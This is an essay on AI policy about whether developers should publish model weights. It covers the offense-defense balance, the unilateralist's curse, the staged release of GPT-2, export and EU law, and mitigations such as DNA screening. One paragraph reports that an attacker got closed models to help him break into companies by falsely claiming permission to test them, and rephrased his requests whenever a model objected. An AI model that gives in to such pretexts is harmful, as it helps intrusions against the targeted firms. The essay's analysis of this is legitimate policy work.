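The best argument for restraint is that a developer can later publish a harmless model it wrongly withheld, but cannot undo the publication of a dangerous one. The delay may harm some users, such as a hospital that needs a model it can run privately, but that harm stops growing once the weights are published. When the evidence about a model's danger is poor, as it is for biology, this is a good reason to wait for more evidence before publishing.

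Keeping powerful models unpublished achieves much less if attackers can get the same help from closed services. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus nine times, and each time he got what he wanted by wording the request less aggressively. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on making computer systems more secure.

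He may well be right about ordinary hacking, since a criminal's requests look much like a security tester's. But few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a closed developer can refuse nearly all such requests without losing many customers, and the most cautious developers already do. Keeping models unpublished therefore probably protects more in biology than in computer security.

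### When does publication help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing research will help attackers or defenders more. They ask whether each group would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each group can use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

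Publication makes the most difference to people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. This zone is wide for published weights, because running a model costs far less than training it. Training Kimi K3 probably cost tens of millions of dollars, while renting the machines to run it costs less than $100 an hour.

The case for publishing is usually strong when the subject is a flaw in well-maintained software. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users less than it appears to. The case is much weaker for details of a pathogen. Vaccines are slow to develop, and there is still none for HIV. Few attackers could work out how to make a dangerous virus on their own, so publication would help them a great deal.

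Some flaws outside biology are just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher described how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge design helps people make a bomb but not build better shelters.

One way to put the test into numbers is to count how long people are in danger. The danger starts on the day attackers have what they need, A, and ends on the day defenders have protection in place, D, so it lasts D − A. Publication brings both days forward, and it helps if it brings D forward by more than A. All the times in this table are invented and run from the same starting day:

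| | Attackers ready | Protection in place | Length of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated software, unpublished | 200 days | 300 days | 100 days |
| Updated software, published | 10 days | 40 days | 30 days |
| Old equipment that gets no fixes, unpublished | 200 days | 3,650 days | 3,450 days |
| Old equipment that gets no fixes, published | 10 days | 3,650 days | 3,640 days |
| Pathogen, unpublished | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
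| Pathogen, published | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |

The same publication can therefore protect a company with automatic updates and endanger a waterworks with old control equipment. The pathogen figures also depend on when defenders start work on a vaccine. If they started four years before publication, they would have it as soon as attackers were ready.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. Their main examples were fake text and cloned voices. Cloned voices deceive people because people trust voices they know, and no software update can change that. A model that finds software flaws is closer to the cases where Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication helps.

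They also warned AI researchers against borrowing arguments from computer security. Microsoft and the other signatories borrowed one six years later, when their letter pointed to open-source software, where transparency has often proved safer than secrecy. The comparison works for flaws in the model itself, because anyone can look for them and propose a repair. But the people who fear a catastrophe worry mostly about weaknesses in hospitals, power grids and human bodies, which access to a model's weights does not directly repair.

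### What if somebody else publishes?

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what they would want the whole field to do. They would set aside the argument, which developers sometimes make, that holding back is pointless because a competitor will soon publish something similar. If everyone accepts that argument, everyone publishes, even developers who would all have preferred that nobody did. Their advice works best when other developers are likely to follow the example. A developer that is sure its competitor will release an equally powerful model next week reduces the risk very little by waiting.

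The opposite problem is that one developer may publish a model even if many others hold back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied groups whose members all mean well and can each act for the whole group. They showed that if each member follows their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone.

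Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published. Each considers the evidence honestly and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty developers it rises to 88 per cent, because the outcome depends on whichever developer errs most in favour of publishing.

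Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people hesitate to act alone when others in the same position have decided against it. If three of the five developers had to agree before publication, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the five developers' mistakes are independent. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together, which weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the proposed remedy. If any one of the five could veto publication, the same calculation gives a 41 per cent chance that a beneficial model would be blocked by mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

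Nobody in the example is greedy or reckless. A developer that wants attention or customers has another reason to publish, so the true risk may be higher than the curse alone implies.

If most developers hold back, they can delay publication even if they can't prevent it. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year. With ten such developers, the chance that at least one publishes within a year is 89 per cent. If eight of them commit to holding back, that chance drops to 36 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the other two publishes within ten years is still 99 per cent. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it, and in biology they would need most of those ten years.

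### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, describes the release of a version with 355 million parameters in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The four releases took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

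Before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University trained their own copy and put it online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and they wanted to show that it wasn't. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

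OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during the staged release. GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, since the students' copy did no known serious harm either, though the delay could instead have prevented misuse. The delay gave outside partners time to study the model and made staged release a familiar idea, but Richard Socher of Salesforce and others criticised OpenAI for it.

Two students could not afford to replicate a leading model today, but several rival companies do so within months. The cost also falls over time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training a model of GPT-2's standard cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. Training Kimi K3 probably cost between $19 million and $60 million. If that cost fell at the same rate, it would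 reach $32,000 to $100,000 seven years after the model's release. Withholding a model therefore protects people only for a limited time, though nobody knows whether costs will keep falling at this rate.

A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

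### What the law allows

In the United States, publishing a model's weights is legal, and no federal law requires the developer to have them tested first. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden setting reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, according to *Beyond the Binary*. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, mentions a voluntary review framework and an executive order that disclaimed mandatory approval before release, but it regards the directive of 12 June against Anthropic as mandatory approval.

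Export law treats closed and published models very differently. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the June directive against Anthropic was a licence requirement. But the main American export regulations exclude "published" information, as Lawfare notes in an article on biological data. A January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of certain closed models also exempted published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later. If Anthropic had published the same two models, the government would have had a much weaker legal case and no service to shut down.

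In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the distillation of American ones. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as developers of closed ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. This objection is strong for the risk from small groups, because most of the best open-weight models are already Chinese.

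The European Union's AI Act applies to any model available in the EU, including one that a foreign company posts on Hugging Face. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most obligations unless they pose "systemic risk" (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of models that do must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect them against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, while estimates for K3 range from just under the threshold to three times the threshold. Even if K3 is below the threshold, it might not qualify for the exemption, because its licence restricts large businesses.

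A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code recognises that published models are hard to monitor and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Mistral, which publishes weights, among the signatories, but none of the leading Chinese developers. None of these rules forbids publication as such.

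China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models alike, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

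### Measures between a ban and free release

An attacker has to obtain a model, run it, acquire whatever else the attack needs, carry the attack out and do enough damage before others respond. Each measure below interferes with a different step.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Obtaining a dangerous model | No, though the results can warn defenders |
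| Tiered release | Obtaining a model without approval | No |
| Limits on chips | Training a model, or running many copies | Only against use on a large scale |
| Checks by hosting companies | Running a large model unnoticed | Yes, for models too big for a home computer |
| Removing altered models from websites | Finding a model without refusals | Partly, against casual users |
| China's draft export controls | Obtaining a new Chinese model | No |
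| DNA synthesis screening | Acquiring biological material | Yes |
| Early detection | Spreading a disease, or staying hidden in a network | Yes |
| Faster response | Turning an attack into a catastrophe | Yes |

Mandatory testing has unusually wide support. Amodei wants it for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says that recent industry proposals are similar. Testing protects people only if a model that fails can't be released. For open weights, the testers also need to retrain the model as an attacker might. Amodei accepts that the system would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China's government has as much reason to fear them as anyone. A national requirement would still reduce the number of developers who could publish a dangerous model, which would help delay such a release.

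For tiered release, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model freely, may release a yellow one only in stages or to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red one. Yellow models are the difficult case, because most of the safeguards that normally make them tolerable, such as identity checks and filters, depend on the developer keeping control. Letting approved researchers download the weights preserves much of the benefit to science, but any of them could leak the weights, as Meta found with LLaMA. Access through a monitored service avoids that problem but lets researchers do less with the model.

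Limits on chips act earliest. Amodei wants them mainly to keep China's government from overtaking the United States, but he adds that they would indirectly make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. They do little against a small group that has already downloaded a model, because eight rented accelerators are enough for K3. Export controls work only at the right "chokepoints", as Khawam puts it, and there is no such point for a file that thousands of people have already copied.

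Intervening through hosting companies is more promising, because a group that wants to run the largest models will usually have to rent machines. The companies could verify their customers and look for signs of misuse, but this would require cooperation across many countries and would become less effective as smaller models improved. Websites can also delete models that someone has altered for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual users, though not to determined ones.

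China's draft controls would require a licence before publication, when refusal can still make a difference. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. But the simplified licensing for open source suggests that Beijing does not intend to stop these releases, and K3 and GLM-5.3 are exempt because they are already public. The controls would reduce the risk only if officials were willing to refuse a licence for a dangerous model, and the draft contains little indication of when they would.

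DNA synthesis screening works no matter how the attacker got the model. A company that makes DNA to order checks each sequence against known dangerous ones and, ideally, checks who the customer is. An attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so a few careless companies can undermine the screening done by the rest. Screening also does nothing against chemical weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't show how much screening would achieve by itself, because the experts judged screening and keeping models closed together.

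Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, discovering the outbreak 20 days sooner leaves authorities with 1/32 as many cases when they begin to act. Steph Guerra of RAND adds that being able to trace an attack quickly could deter even a state with a weapons programme, which model safeguards would hardly slow down. It would do much less to deter a group that expected to die in the attack.

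In computer security, the equivalents are ordinary precautions such as separating networks and keeping backups offline. These limit the damage whether an attacker used a published model, a closed one or none at all. Stockpiles of masks and medicines are also useful against natural pandemics, so both kinds of measure are worth having even if the fear of small groups proves exaggerated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that there is little evidence yet of how well most such measures work against AI-enabled attacks. It also finds that industry-linked initiatives have committed only tens of millions of dollars to building resilience, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.
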